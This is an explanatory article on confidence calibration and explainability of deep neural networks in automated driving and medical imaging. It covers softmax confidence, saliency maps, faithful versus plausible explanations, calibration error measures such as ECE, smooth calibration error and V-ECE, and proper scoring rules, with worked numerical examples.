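# Explainability and Confidence Calibration of Deep Neural Networks in Safety-Critical Use

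## What confidence and explanation are, and why cars and clinics need both

A deep neural network (DNN) is a computer model made of many layers of adjustable numbers. Engineers train it on examples until it maps an input, such as a photograph of a road or a chest X-ray, to an output, such as "pedestrian" or "pneumonia". Automated cars use DNNs to recognise what is around them, and hospitals use them to help with diagnosis. Every DNN is sometimes wrong, and in a car or a clinic a wrong output can kill someone. The people who build, approve or depend on these systems therefore want to know how likely each output is to be correct and what it was based on. A network's confidence is the number it gives for that likelihood, and the network is well calibrated if these numbers match how often it is actually right. Explainability is the extent to which people can find out what an output was based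 on.

### From an image to a confidence

The networks that matter most here are classifiers, which sort inputs into a fixed list of classes. An image enters as a list of its pixels' brightness values. Each unit in the next layer multiplies those values by its own weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. A popular one, the rectified linear unit, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a toy network with two inputs. When the inputs are 0 and 1, the three sums in the first hidden layer are 1, −2 and 1, which the function turns into 1, 0 and 1. A working network repeats this step through many layers, often with millions of weights. Every step of the arithmetic can be inspected, but nobody can tell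 from it why the network chose a particular class.

The last layer produces one raw score for each class, the logit. A function named softmax then turns the logits z into positive numbers that sum to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

An X-ray classifier with three classes, pneumonia, fluid and healthy, might give one image the logits 4, 2 and 1. Softmax turns these into about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The network predicts pneumonia, the class with the largest number, and its confidence is that number, 0.84.

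The softmax formula turns any three numbers into what looks like a set of probabilities, so an output of 0.84 does not by itself mean an 84% chance of pneumonia. If the logits are halved to 2, 1 and 0.5, the answer is still pneumonia, but the confidence drops to 0.63. Only a comparison with real patients can show which figure is closer to the truth. Penso (2025) likewise notes in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* that softmax output has the mathematical form of a probability distribution but is not necessarily the true one, and that networks are often overconfident.

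A network's confidence can be most misleading where this does the most harm, on inputs unlike anything in the training data. *On the Role of Explainability and Uncertainty in Ensuring Safety* (Falconmore, 2022) reproduces a two-class example in which a point far from all the training data receives probability 1. This happens because the network applies softmax to a single best estimate of the score and ignores how uncertain that estimate is. Averaging the softmax output over the whole range of credible scores lowers the probability to 0.5, which favors neither class.

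### Calibration

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write Ŷ for the predicted class, Y for the true one and P̂ for the confidence. A network is perfectly calibrated if

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1.

A network is perfectly calibrated if, among all the predictions it makes with confidence p, a share p are correct. Of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, for example, 80 should be correct. No real network meets this standard exactly, and nobody could confirm it from a finite sample, because confidence varies continuously and few predictions share the same value. Researchers therefore group predictions of similar confidence and average the gaps between each group's confidence and accuracy, which gives the expected calibration error.

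Calibration is defined over groups of predictions. A patient either has pneumonia or does not, so no single case can prove a confidence of 0.8 right or wrong. Calibration also does not guarantee that a program is useful. If 90% of the people who come for a scan are healthy, a program that answers "healthy" with a confidence of 0.9 for every scan is perfectly calibrated but never finds a sick patient. For this reason, *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) also calls for refinement in health care and autonomous vehicles, meaning that confidence should be high on correct answers and low on mistakes so that users can tell them apart.

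### Explanation

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), deliberately defines an explanation broadly, as "the evidence, support, or reasoning related to a system's output or process". The definition does not require an explanation to be correct or even intelligible; NIST makes those separate principles. For an image classifier, the usual form of explanation is a saliency map, an overlay marking the regions of the input that mattered most. Falconmore gives the example of a traffic-sign classifier. By looking at which parts of the photograph influenced the output, a person can check that the network used the sign and not the scenery behind it.

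A saliency map is a local explanation, which explains one prediction. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour over all inputs. In a simple statistical model such as logistic regression, the coefficients provide both. They show how much each factor counts in general, and multiplying them by one patient's values shows what counted for that patient. A DNN has no such short list of coefficients, so a global explanation usually takes the form of a second, simpler model that approximates the first. An investigator studying one misread stop sign needs a local explanation, while an official who must approve the classifier for every road in the country needs a global one, because even many reassuring saliency maps are weak evidence of how the classifier will handle a new photograph.

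Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. An explanation can have either property without the other. For example, an engineer could train a second program on human-written justifications so that it writes justifications for a classifier's answers. These will sound sensible, but nothing makes them reflect what the classifier computed.

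Their most instructive example is a fictional system that highlights words in a text to explain a classifier's answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. People who use this system will make better decisions, because they will distrust any answer that comes with highlighted punctuation, even though every explanation is false. The highlights are in effect a confidence score, so better decisions by users don't prove that an explanation is faithful to the model. Asking people whether an explanation looks right can't prove it either, since people who already knew how the model worked would not need an explanation.

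Faithfulness also comes in degrees. An explanation simplifies, so it loses something, and Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given use. Even that is hard to measure, because nobody can observe a model's "reasoning" directly and researchers have to rely on indirect tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a 2026 thesis, still lists validation as an open problem because the results of those tests vary across tasks and models.

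An explanation is dangerous when it is plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation that has little to do with how the model works. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) warns that such an explanation may deceive users about why a model behaves as it does. Kshirsagar writes in *Trustworthy AI for Safety-Critical Perception and Decision Systems* that, in a hospital, it may reassure a clinician while hiding a spurious shortcut.

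### Who uses them

At 50 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 14 metres every second. Its software has milliseconds to turn a detection into braking or steering, which is enough time to use a confidence score but not for a person to study a visual explanation. Guo and colleagues write that if the network that detects obstructions is unsure whether something is in the way, the car should rely more on its other sensors when deciding whether to brake. This works only if the confidence is calibrated. A camera network that reports 0.95 confidence but is right only six times in ten will outweigh a more reliable radar signal.

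Falconmore adds an example from steering. An obstacle stands in the middle of the road, and swerving left is as good as swerving right. An ordinary network may switch between left and right from one moment to the next, and so keep heading towards the obstacle. A Bayesian neural network, which replaces each fixed weight with a probability distribution, can signal uncertainty about which way to steer, and the rest of the system can act on it.

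People need different explanations of a self-driving car's behaviour depending on their role. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (2021) divides the audience into road users, developers, regulators and insurers, and company executives. A passenger may be content with a simple explanation of why the car stopped, but an engineer debugging the system needs far more detail. IEEE 7001, a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, sets separate levels of transparency for each group it covers. According to IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, users need a simple way to understand what the system is doing and why, certifiers need to examine its processes, and investigators need to trace the internal steps that may have led to an accident. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) also includes bystanders and lawyers.

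*Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2024) reviewed 135 papers and found that only 67 specified the intended audience. It is hard to judge an explanation without knowing who it is for. NIST notes that some readers may get little use from an accurate, detailed account, and that a brief, clear one may leave out most of what happened.

On 9 November 2026 the US road-safety regulator opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles of the robotaxi company Waymo over school-bus safety violations, as reported in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). A log of confidence values could help investigators establish whether a network was unsure at the time, but they would need more than that to learn why a car behaved as it did. Huang and colleagues make the same division in their idea of trustworthiness, which they take from the car and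 aircraft industries. It requires certification before a product goes on sale and explanation whenever someone needs it afterwards, including during a formal investigation of unexpected behaviour.

Clinics usually have time for a person to check a prediction, and confidence determines which cases that person sees. Penso describes this arrangement in medical imaging, where a physician reviews images with low-confidence predictions, and warns that skipping the review because of a confident mistake can be disastrous. Suppose a hospital lets software report X-rays unaided whenever confidence is at least 0.95, and 1,000 scans a month pass that mark. If the network is calibrated, at most about 50 of those reports are wrong. If it is right only 85% of the time on those scans, 150 are wrong, and no doctor has seen any of them. For the cases that do reach a doctor, the screen may show the confidence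 and a saliency map together before the doctor decides. These can help the doctor judge how closely to examine the image and where to look.

### Why neither is enough alone

Guo and colleagues linked confidence to explanation in 2017, when they gave self-driving cars, automated health care and interpretability as reasons to care about calibration. They argued that people have a natural feel for probabilities and that a good confidence estimate helps a user decide whether to trust a network whose decisions are hard to interpret. NIST went further and made confidence part of explainability. Under its "knowledge limits" principle, a system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for and only when it is sufficiently confident in its output. For example, a program that identifies birds might report that it has found a bird but that the photograph is too blurred for it to name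 the species.

Confidence and explanation are separate properties, and a model that is good at one may be bad at the other. In an invented example, technicians at hospital A place a small metal letter in the corner of every X-ray from the emergency ward. Out of 1,000 scans, 200 carry the letter, and 160 of those show pneumonia. Of the 800 scans without the letter, 80 show pneumonia. A classifier learns to use only the letter. When the letter is present, it outputs "pneumonia" with confidence 0.8 and is right for 160 of the 200 scans. When the letter is absent, it outputs "no pneumonia" with confidence 0.9 and is right for 720 of the 800. The classifier is perfectly calibrated at hospital A, even though it uses no information from the lungs.

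No calibration test at hospital A can reveal that this classifier relies on the letter in the corner of the X-ray. A faithful saliency map would reveal it on the first scan by highlighting that corner. At hospital B, every X-ray carries the letter, but only one patient in ten has pneumonia. The classifier would label every patient there as having pneumonia, with confidence 0.8, and be right 10% of the time.

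A calibration check at hospital B would eventually expose the fault as a huge gap between confidence and accuracy, but the check needs confirmed diagnoses from hospital B, and patients pass through while doctors collect them. The gap also wouldn't show what caused the fault. An engineer who saw only the numbers might try temperature scaling, the standard repair, which divides all the logits by one fitted number. This leaves every predicted class unchanged, so the classifier would still predict pneumonia for everyone, and with two classes its confidence in the predicted class could never fall below 0.5.

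A classifier can also be badly calibrated even when its explanations are faithful. Suppose a second classifier does examine the lungs, and its saliency maps faithfully mark the cloudy tissue it used. It reports 0.99 confidence on every scan but is right on 80% of them. A radiologist would approve of each map, yet none of them reveals that one answer in five is wrong. Dividing the network's logits by about 3.3 lowers its confidence from 0.99 to 0.80 and makes it calibrated. A map of how strongly each pixel affects the winning logit shrinks by the same factor everywhere, so it looks the same once it is scaled for display and cannot show whether the network is overconfident.

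It is more debatable whether every system must offer both. NIST accepts that some AI systems may not need explanations, and it warns that explanations can expose trade secrets or, if inaccurate, lead a human examiner to the wrong decision. Calibration is also easier to enforce. An auditor can check confidence against actual outcomes but has no comparable record for checking whether an explanation is faithful, so a rule that requires explanations is easier to satisfy with one that is merely plausible. But calibration would not have helped the patients at hospital B, because the problem could be found beforehand only by asking what the classifier was using.

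Their argument also depends on robustness, which is how well a model's behaviour holds up when its inputs change, whether by accident or on purpose. Fairness here means that a model does not systematically serve some groups of people worse than others. A model would be unfair, for example, if its confidence were right on average but too high for one group and too low for another.

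## How miscalibration is measured

To measure calibration, engineers run a trained network on new cases with known answers and compare its confidence with how often it is right. They can group the predictions and combine the results in several ways, and the choice can affect which of two networks looks better calibrated.

### Reliability diagrams and calibration error

A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. To draw one, Guo and colleagues divide the range from 0 to 1 into intervals of equal width, or bins, and sort the test predictions into them by confidence. For each bin B they compute two averages:

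acc(B) = correct predictions in B / all predictions in B

conf(B) = sum of the confidences in B / all predictions in B

Each bin becomes a bar as high as its accuracy. If the network is calibrated, the bars end on the diagonal line where accuracy equals confidence. A bar that ends below the diagonal indicates overconfidence, and one that ends above it indicates underconfidence. Guo and colleagues drew two such diagrams for CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The bars for LeNet, a five-layer design from 1998, end close to the diagonal, while those for a 110-layer design from 2016 end well below it.

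The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number by averaging the gaps, with each bin weighted by its share of the n predictions:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

The maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any bin:

maxₘ |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Guo and colleagues suggest maximum calibration error for high-risk uses, where the worst gap between confidence and accuracy may matter more than the average gap, which expected calibration error measures. To illustrate both measures, suppose a network makes 100 predictions that fall into three bins.

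| Mean confidence | Predictions | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 20 | 14 | 0.70 | 0.10 (underconfident) | 0.020 |
| 0.80 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.10 (overconfident) | 0.030 |
| 0.97 | 50 | 43 | 0.86 | 0.11 (overconfident) | 0.055 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.105, so confidence differs from accuracy by about ten percentage points on average. The maximum calibration error is 0.11.

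Both the ECE and the maximum calibration error can mislead. A bin with 1% of the predictions and a gap of 0.50 adds only 0.005 to the ECE, even if it contains the cases most likely to end in a crash. The maximum calibration error would reveal that gap, but nearly empty bins can distort it. A bin that contains only one prediction, a wrong one with a confidence of 0.95, is enough to raise it to 0.95. The diagram helps only if it comes with the number of predictions in each bin, because a bar based on one case looks the same as a bar based on a thousand.

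### Too few bins or too many

If all 100 predictions are put into a single bin, the mean confidence is 0.845, the accuracy is 0.78, and the gap falls to 0.065, although the network is the same. In the 0.60 group, the network had 2 more correct answers than its confidence implied, and in the other groups it had 3 and 5.5 fewer. With separate bins, these deviations add up to 10.5 answers. In a single bin, the 2 extra correct answers offset part of the 8.5-answer shortfall, leaving 6.5. Merging bins can lower the ECE but cannot raise it.

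Narrow bins, by contrast, make the measurement noisy. A calibrated network would get 12 of the 20 predictions at 0.60 right on average, but chance alone would typically shift that count by about 2, so the 14 correct answers could easily be chance. So could the 21 correct answers at 0.80, where the expected number is 24. Only the top bin gives strong evidence of miscalibration, because it has 43 correct answers instead of 48.5 and chance would typically shift the count by only 1.2. Since the ECE uses absolute values, chance deviations in different bins add up. If every prediction had exactly its bin's mean confidence, a perfectly calibrated network would still score about 0.044 on this test.

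*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) identifies the same two errors, cancellation within bins and sampling noise, and calls for ECE estimates to account for both. Chatterjee and Barber (2026) prove in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* that, for a version of the ECE that squares the gaps, noise can shift the average estimate by up to K/n, where K is the number of bins and n is the number of test cases. Using more bins therefore requires more test cases to keep this bound the same.

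Kipnis (2026), in *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing*, works out how many bins a test can afford. The setting is slightly different, because the model predicts a whole probability distribution for a quantity such as a distance, and the calibration error is the area between two curves. In the example, the model's probabilities swing between too high and too low 50 times across the range, the total error ε is 0.127, and there are 5,000 test cases. With few bins the swings cancel out, and with very many bins each one holds too few cases to reveal them. If the probabilities of a false alarm and of a missed fault may add up to at most R, the largest usable number of bins is

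n²ε⁴ / (8 · [Φ⁻¹(1 − R/2)]²)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For R = 0.1 this gives 303 bins. The error enters to the fourth power, so a fault half as large would leave room for fewer than 20.

A common improvement is to use equal-mass bins, which all hold the same number of predictions. Many networks give most of their answers with confidence close to 1, so equal-width bins in the lower part of the range are almost empty. In simulations based on an image classifier, *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that equal-mass bins generally gave a less biased estimate, and that the best number of bins changed with the number of test cases. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derived the number of bins that minimises their bound on the bias. This number grows with the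 cube root of the number of test cases, so it only doubles when there are eight times as many cases. Another method, described in *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026), keeps adding bins as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next, because a drop in accuracy at higher confidence is likely a sign of noise.

Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut (2025), in *Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration*, cite a proof that for any set of bins there is some network whose binned error is wrong by at least 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is the worst case, but the choice of bins also affects results for ordinary networks. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, computed ECE with 5 bins and again with 2,000 for many saved versions of a small CIFAR-100 image classifier, each corrected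 with temperature scaling. Whether the more accurate versions looked better or worse calibrated depended on the number of bins. A buyer who compares two suppliers' ECE figures without knowing the bins may therefore choose the wrong network.

### How a tiny change moves the error from 0 to 0.5

ECE has another fault that more data and better bins cannot fix, because it is part of the definition. Gopalan and Hu (2025) demonstrate it with a yes-or-no question in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, a survey of how to define and measure calibration. Here p is the probability the network gives to "yes", and y is 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. The exact ECE, without any bins, is the average distance between p and the actual frequency of "yes" among the cases that received p.

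A small change in a network's outputs can cause a large change in its ECE. Suppose half of all cases are positive and the network outputs 0.5 for every case, which gives an ECE of 0. Changing each output by 0.001, to 0.499 for negative cases and 0.501 for positive ones, raises the ECE to 0.499. None of the cases at 0.499 are positive and all of those at 0.501 are, so the gap between output and outcome is 0.499 in both groups.

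Binning does not remove this jump, but the jump appears only when a bin boundary separates the two outputs. With 11 bins of equal width, 0.5 lies in the middle of a bin, so both outputs fall in that bin and the error is 0. With 10 bins, 0.5 is a boundary, so the outputs fall in different bins and the error is 0.499. Engineers usually treat such late decimal places as meaningless and often round them away to make a network run faster, so they can hardly rely on a safety measure that depends on them.

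### The classes that do not win

The ECE in Guo and colleagues' form also checks only the confidence in the predicted class, so with more than two classes it can miss errors in the other probabilities. Suppose an X-ray classifier gives each patient in a group a probability of 0.70 for pneumonia, 0.25 for healthy and 0.05 for a tumour. Of these patients, 70% have pneumonia, 5% are healthy and 25% have a tumour. The top-class calibration error is 0, yet tumours are five times as common as the output implies, and a doctor who relied on the 0.05 might not order a further scan.

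Class-wise calibration error would reveal this. It compares the predicted probability of each class with how often that class occurs, then averages the gaps across classes. In the example the gaps are 0, 0.20 and 0.20, which average to 0.13. With 100 classes, most probabilities are close to zero and so are most of the gaps, so the average can hide a large gap for one dangerous class among 99 harmless ones. The error for that class should then be reported separately.

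Full calibration is stricter still: among all cases given the same set of class probabilities, each class must occur as often as predicted. Hegazy and colleagues explain that nobody can estimate the distance from this standard without further assumptions, and that even with them, the number of test cases needed grows exponentially with the number of classes. Object detectors, which also have to locate each object, need a different version of calibration error.

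### Measures that change gradually

Gopalan and Hu list four requirements for a good measure. It should keep the benefits of calibration for decision-makers, be possible to estimate from a reasonable amount of data, change only slightly when the model's outputs change slightly, and extend beyond yes-or-no questions. ECE meets only the first requirement, and no known measure meets all four.

The smooth calibration error meets the first three. It comes from another way of writing the ECE. Let an auditor choose a weight w(p) between −1 and 1 for every possible output p, and then average w(p) · (y − p) over all cases. The ECE equals the largest average the auditor can reach. In the example of the small change, the best choice is a weight of −1 at 0.499 and +1 at 0.501, so the ECE jumps because the weights may jump. The smooth calibration error allows only weights that change gradually:

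smCE = max over w of E[w(p) · (y − p)], where |w(p) − w(p′)| ≤ |p − p′|

The weights at 0.499 and 0.501 can now differ by at most 0.002, and the error comes to about 0.0005.

Distance to calibration expresses the same idea more directly, as the smallest average change to the outputs that would make the network perfectly calibrated. In the example, moving every output back to 0.5 is enough, so the distance is 0.001. Gopalan and Hu propose this distance as the ground truth for judging other measures. It is hard to compute directly because that would mean searching through every calibrated predictor. The smooth calibration error approximates it, and is always within a factor of two of the smallest distance that fits the recorded outputs and outcomes.

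The true distance can be larger than that smallest value. Two networks can produce identical records of outputs and outcomes even though one is at least 0.1 away from calibration and the other at most 0.02, because cases with the same output may have different inputs, which the record does not contain. The number of test cases needed to estimate the distance also grows exponentially with the number of classes, so this measure, too, is impractical when there are many classes.

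People who prefer bins can use the interval calibration error, which is the smallest sum of the binned error and the width of the widest bin over all possible sets of bins. A single bin covering all predictions lets errors cancel, but its width adds 1 to the total. Adding the width makes results with different bins comparable, and the total gives an upper limit on the distance to calibration.

### What miscalibration costs someone who acts on it

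A user may care more about the consequences of a gap than its size. Gopalan and Hu give the example of someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, who loses 0.1 by carrying it on a dry day and 0.9 by getting wet without it. The best rule is then to carry it whenever the chance of rain is at least 0.1. No other rule based on the forecast does better if the forecast is calibrated, but another rule may do better if it is miscalibrated. The difference in payoff is how much the user loses by trusting the forecast.

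The same calculation works for the 100 predictions above. Suppose they are X-ray reports, an uncaught error costs 1, and a doctor's review costs 0.1 and always catches the error. A review is worthwhile when the chance of an error is above 0.1, so a hospital that trusts the confidence reviews every report with confidence below 0.90. Reviewing the 50 less confident reports costs 5 and the mistakes in the 0.97 group cost 7, for a total of 12. If the hospital knew that the 0.97 group is right only 86% of the time, it would review everything, at a cost of 10. Miscalibration adds 2 to the cost per 100 reports. If a review cost 0.5 instead, the threshold would be 0.50. All three groups are above it in both confidence and accuracy, so the hospital would review nothing either way, and the same miscalibration would add no cost.

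The calibration decision loss is the largest such loss over all possible decisions, with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For yes-or-no questions, it lies between the square of the ECE and twice the ECE, depending on how the errors are spread. If a network always outputs 0.50 and the true frequency is 0.55, the ECE is 0.05 and the loss can reach 0.10, because anyone whose threshold lies between 0.50 and 0.55 makes the wrong choice in every case. If the outputs are spread evenly over the probability range and each is 0.05 too high, the ECE is again 0.05, but the loss is below 0.003, because the errors change the choice only in the few cases close to any one threshold.

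This measure has a clear practical meaning, but like the ECE, it jumps when outputs change slightly and takes a lot of data to estimate. Smooth calibration error is easier to estimate but gives decision makers a weaker guarantee. A smooth calibration error of ε guarantees only that the loss is of the order of √ε, and only for people whose choices change gradually with the forecast or include some randomness.

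Hegazy and colleagues propose utility calibration, which starts from one user's stated payoffs. For each case, it compares the payoff the user would expect from the network's probabilities with the payoff the user receives. It then finds the range of expected payoffs in which the total discrepancy is largest. The method needs no bins and works with many classes. If this largest discrepancy is ε, a user who acts whenever the expected payoff passes some threshold could gain at most 2ε by first rescaling the expectations in any way that keeps their order. Someone must specify the payoffs first, and the guarantee covers only those payoffs. A calibrated network may still support poor decisions, because the method measures only whether the expected payoff is reliable.

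### Brier score and log loss

Unlike the measures so far, proper scoring rules reward a network for being informative. They score each probability against the outcome, and a rule is proper if reporting the true probability gives the best score on average. The two most common are the Brier score and the log loss, and lower is better for both. For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is the average of (p − y)². With more classes, it sums the squared differences across classes before averaging. The log loss, or negative log likelihood, is the average of −log(probability given to the true class), and it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. On a yes-or-no question, a wrong answer at confidence 0.99 adds 0.98 to the Brier total and 4.6 to the log loss total, before averaging. A wrong answer at confidence 1 makes the log loss infinite.

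A short calculation shows how a score combines calibration with informativeness. If an event has a true chance of 0.7 and the network outputs r, the expected Brier score is

0.7(1 − r)² + 0.3r² = (r − 0.7)² + 0.21

The first term is the penalty for a wrong probability and vanishes only at r = 0.7. The 0.21 remains even then, because the event itself is uncertain. Over many cases, let c be the actual frequency of the event among the cases that received output p. Then

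Brier score = E[(p − c)²] + E[c(1 − c)]

The first part is a squared calibration error. The second is the uncertainty that remains once the output is known, and it is small when the network separates likely cases from unlikely ones. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that every proper score splits in this way. For the log loss, the calibration part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and the second part is entropy.

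A program that gives every patient the base rate is calibrated, but it does not help a doctor decide whom to examine first. If 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, a program that outputs 0.10 for everyone has a Brier score of 0.09. The calibration part of that score is 0, and all the rest is remaining uncertainty. A second program outputs 0.40 for 200 patients, of whom 80 are ill, and 0.025 for the other 800, of whom 20 are ill. It is also perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.0675, and its log loss is 0.23, compared with 0.33 for the first program. The second program does help the doctor decide, yet any measure of calibration alone rates the two as equal.

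If each of the 100 predictions has its bin's mean confidence, and the score compares that confidence with whether the answer was correct, the Brier score is 0.176, of which 0.011 comes from miscalibration and 0.165 from remaining uncertainty. A program that gave the same answers with a constant confidence of 0.78 would score slightly better, at 0.172. The network's confidence does contain information about which answers are right, but miscalibration raises the score by more than this information lowers it. Replacing each bin's confidence with its accuracy would lower the network's score to 0.165, which is better than the constant-confidence program's score.

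A Brier score cannot replace a calibration measure. Gopalan and Hu point out that a poor score may mean that the outcome is largely random or that the model is too simple to predict it, and the score alone is not enough to tell which. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, add that the score of a perfectly calibrated network need not approach zero however many test cases there are. The relevant quantity for calibration is how much a simple correction could lower the score. Fujisawa and Futami (2025), in *L2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error*, build on the result that the largest reduction in the Brier score from any gradual adjustment of the outputs lies between the square of the smooth calibration error and twice that error.

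### Newer estimators and their price

The measures published in 2025 and 2026 address different weaknesses of the binned ECE. Hartline and colleagues focus on incentives, because on a finite test a predictor that knows the true probabilities can score worse than one that ignores the inputs. Suppose the true probabilities are spread between 1/3 and 2/3, and the predictor reports each of them exactly. Because its outputs all differ, the exact ECE compares each one with a single outcome of 0 or 1 and is at least 1/3. A predictor that always outputs 0.5 pools all the cases, and its error shrinks towards 0 as the test grows. Hartline and colleagues prove that all previously known calibration measures, including smooth calibration error, favour the constant answer in this way. A company that selected networks by such a measure would have a reason to prefer vaguer outputs.

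A calibration measure is truthful if reporting the true probabilities gives the lowest expected error. One such measure uses only two bins. It splits the outputs at a boundary q and, on each side, adds up p − y, the predicted probability minus the actual outcome. It then squares the two sums, adds them and divides by the square of the number of cases. The error is the average of this result over all positions of q. Outputs of 0.499 and 0.501 fall on different sides for only one boundary in 500, so a tiny change in the outputs barely changes the error. The method is also fast because it only requires sorting the outputs and passing through them once.

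Lu and colleagues extended the approach to many classes. Their measure divides by the square of the total number of cases instead of averaging within each bin. This makes the contribution of noise the same whatever the network outputs, so pooling cases no longer brings an advantage. On CIFAR-100, their class-wise error ranked networks in nearly the same order with different numbers of bins. However, the result is no longer an average gap in percentage points. For a calibrated network it is in effect a Brier score divided by the number of cases, so a lower value may come from more informative outputs rather than better calibration. Rankings are also reliable only among networks that are already roughly calibrated, and Lu and colleagues warn that this may exclude language models after their final stages of training.

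Chatterjee and Barber remove the bins altogether. Their rankECE sorts the test cases by output and multiplies the errors of neighbours:

rankECE = (1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ)(yᵢ₊₁ − pᵢ₊₁)

Neighbouring cases have almost the same output. If the network is calibrated, their errors are as likely to have opposite signs as the same sign, after allowing for size, so the products of their errors average to zero. If the network is overconfident in that region, both errors tend to be negative and their product tends to be positive. In tests on product reviews with four language classifiers, the average product came closer to the squared ECE than binned estimates did. Ten bins were adequate for two of the classifiers but unreliable for the other two. Using one bin per 20 cases gave estimates that stayed too high as the data grew.

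The method handles only yes-or-no outcomes and squared gaps, and it can miss miscalibration that alternates very quickly between too high and too low. No method can fully avoid that last problem. Chatterjee and Barber adapt a proof that, without assumptions about the network, every estimator of the squared ECE can be wrong by a fixed amount on average, however large the test set. For a network whose outputs include a range around 0.5, that amount is at least 0.125. Any guarantee therefore requires assuming that the gap does not change too sharply between neighbouring outputs, which is plausible for most networks.

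V-ECE, from Berta and colleagues, estimates calibration error by training a second model to correct the network's probabilities. The estimate is the amount by which the correction improves a suitable score on cases the second model has not seen. For the 100 predictions, the best correction lowers the Brier score from 0.176 to 0.165, and the difference of 0.011 is the squared calibration error. An imperfect correction achieves only part of the possible improvement, so on average the estimate is never above the true error. For yes-or-no outcomes, the method can also separate overconfidence from underconfidence, and with more classes it can do so for the predicted class. In the bin example, 0.085 of the ECE of 0.105 is overconfidence and 0.020 is underconfidence.

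Berta and colleagues compared 17 estimators for two classes and 5 for more than two, using the outputs of 344 classifiers of tabular data. They trained a separate model to learn each classifier's pattern of miscalibration and drew new outcomes from that model, so that the true error was known. With two classes, most estimators that reuse the test cases to fit their correction overestimated the true error in 69 to 98% of trials, compared with 13 to 34% for versions of V-ECE. With more than two classes, V-ECE was the most accurate estimator and typically recovered about 72% of the true error. For squared errors, it recovered only 30 to 37%. With two classes, the ordinary ECE with 15 equal-mass bins was statistically as accurate as V-ECE for the average gap, so V-ECE is most useful when there are many classes. V-ECE takes roughly 2 seconds per 1,000 cases on a laptop.

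A high V-ECE is strong evidence that a network is miscalibrated. Because the estimate tends to be too low, however, a low V-ECE may only mean that the second model failed to detect the miscalibration. Approving a network for safety-critical use therefore also requires an upper limit on the error.

### What to report, and on how many cases

Every report should include a reliability diagram with the number of cases and an error bar for each bin, because it shows where confidence and accuracy differ and which differences could be due to chance. An ECE with equal-mass bins makes the result comparable with other work, provided the report states the number of bins and repeats the calculation with several other numbers. If the ranking of two networks changes with the number of bins, the ECE does not show which is better calibrated. The smooth calibration error does not jump when predictions change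 slightly. The Brier score or log loss, reported alongside accuracy, reveals a network that is calibrated because it makes nearly the same prediction for every case. Dangerous classes need separate figures. If a threshold is already in place, such as a rule that software may report an X-ray on its own when its confidence is 0.95 or above, the most useful single figure is the accuracy of the predictions that meet the threshold.

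The number of test cases needed depends on the precision required. To estimate a bin's accuracy to within 0.02 with 95% certainty when it is near 0.90, an engineer needs about 860 cases in that bin, or 8,600 for ten bins of equal mass. A precision of 0.01 takes four times as many, about 35,000 for the ten bins. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) gives the general rule that the binned ECE needs a number of cases proportional to B/ε² for B bins and a precision of ε. The measure of Hartline and colleagues needs a number proportional to 1/ε², with no factor for bins, to distinguish a calibrated network from one with a smooth calibration error of ε. This makes it attractive for a hospital with hundreds of confirmed diagnoses rather than tens of thousands.

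Measures of miscalibration assume independent cases with correct labels, drawn from the setting where the network will be used. A thousand frames from one drive contain far less information than a thousand frames from different drives, and when experts disagree on a label, the correct answer is itself uncertain. The test data must also include enough cases from each group of patients or road users, particularly for multicalibration, which requires calibration within many overlapping groups.

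Checking the highest confidence scores takes the most data, and these scores are often the ones that let a machine act without a person. To show with 95% certainty that fewer than one in 1,000 outputs above some confidence threshold are wrong, a tester needs about 3,000 such outputs with no mistakes. With only 300 outputs and no mistakes, the tester can show only that the error rate is below about one in 100.

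## Why networks are miscalibrated and how it is corrected

Engineers usually train a classifier by adjusting its weights to lower the log loss. Because log loss is a proper scoring rule, a flexible enough network trained on unlimited data would end up calibrated. Real networks learn from limited data, and a large network can learn to classify nearly all of its training examples correctly. After that, training can still lower the log loss by making the network more confident.

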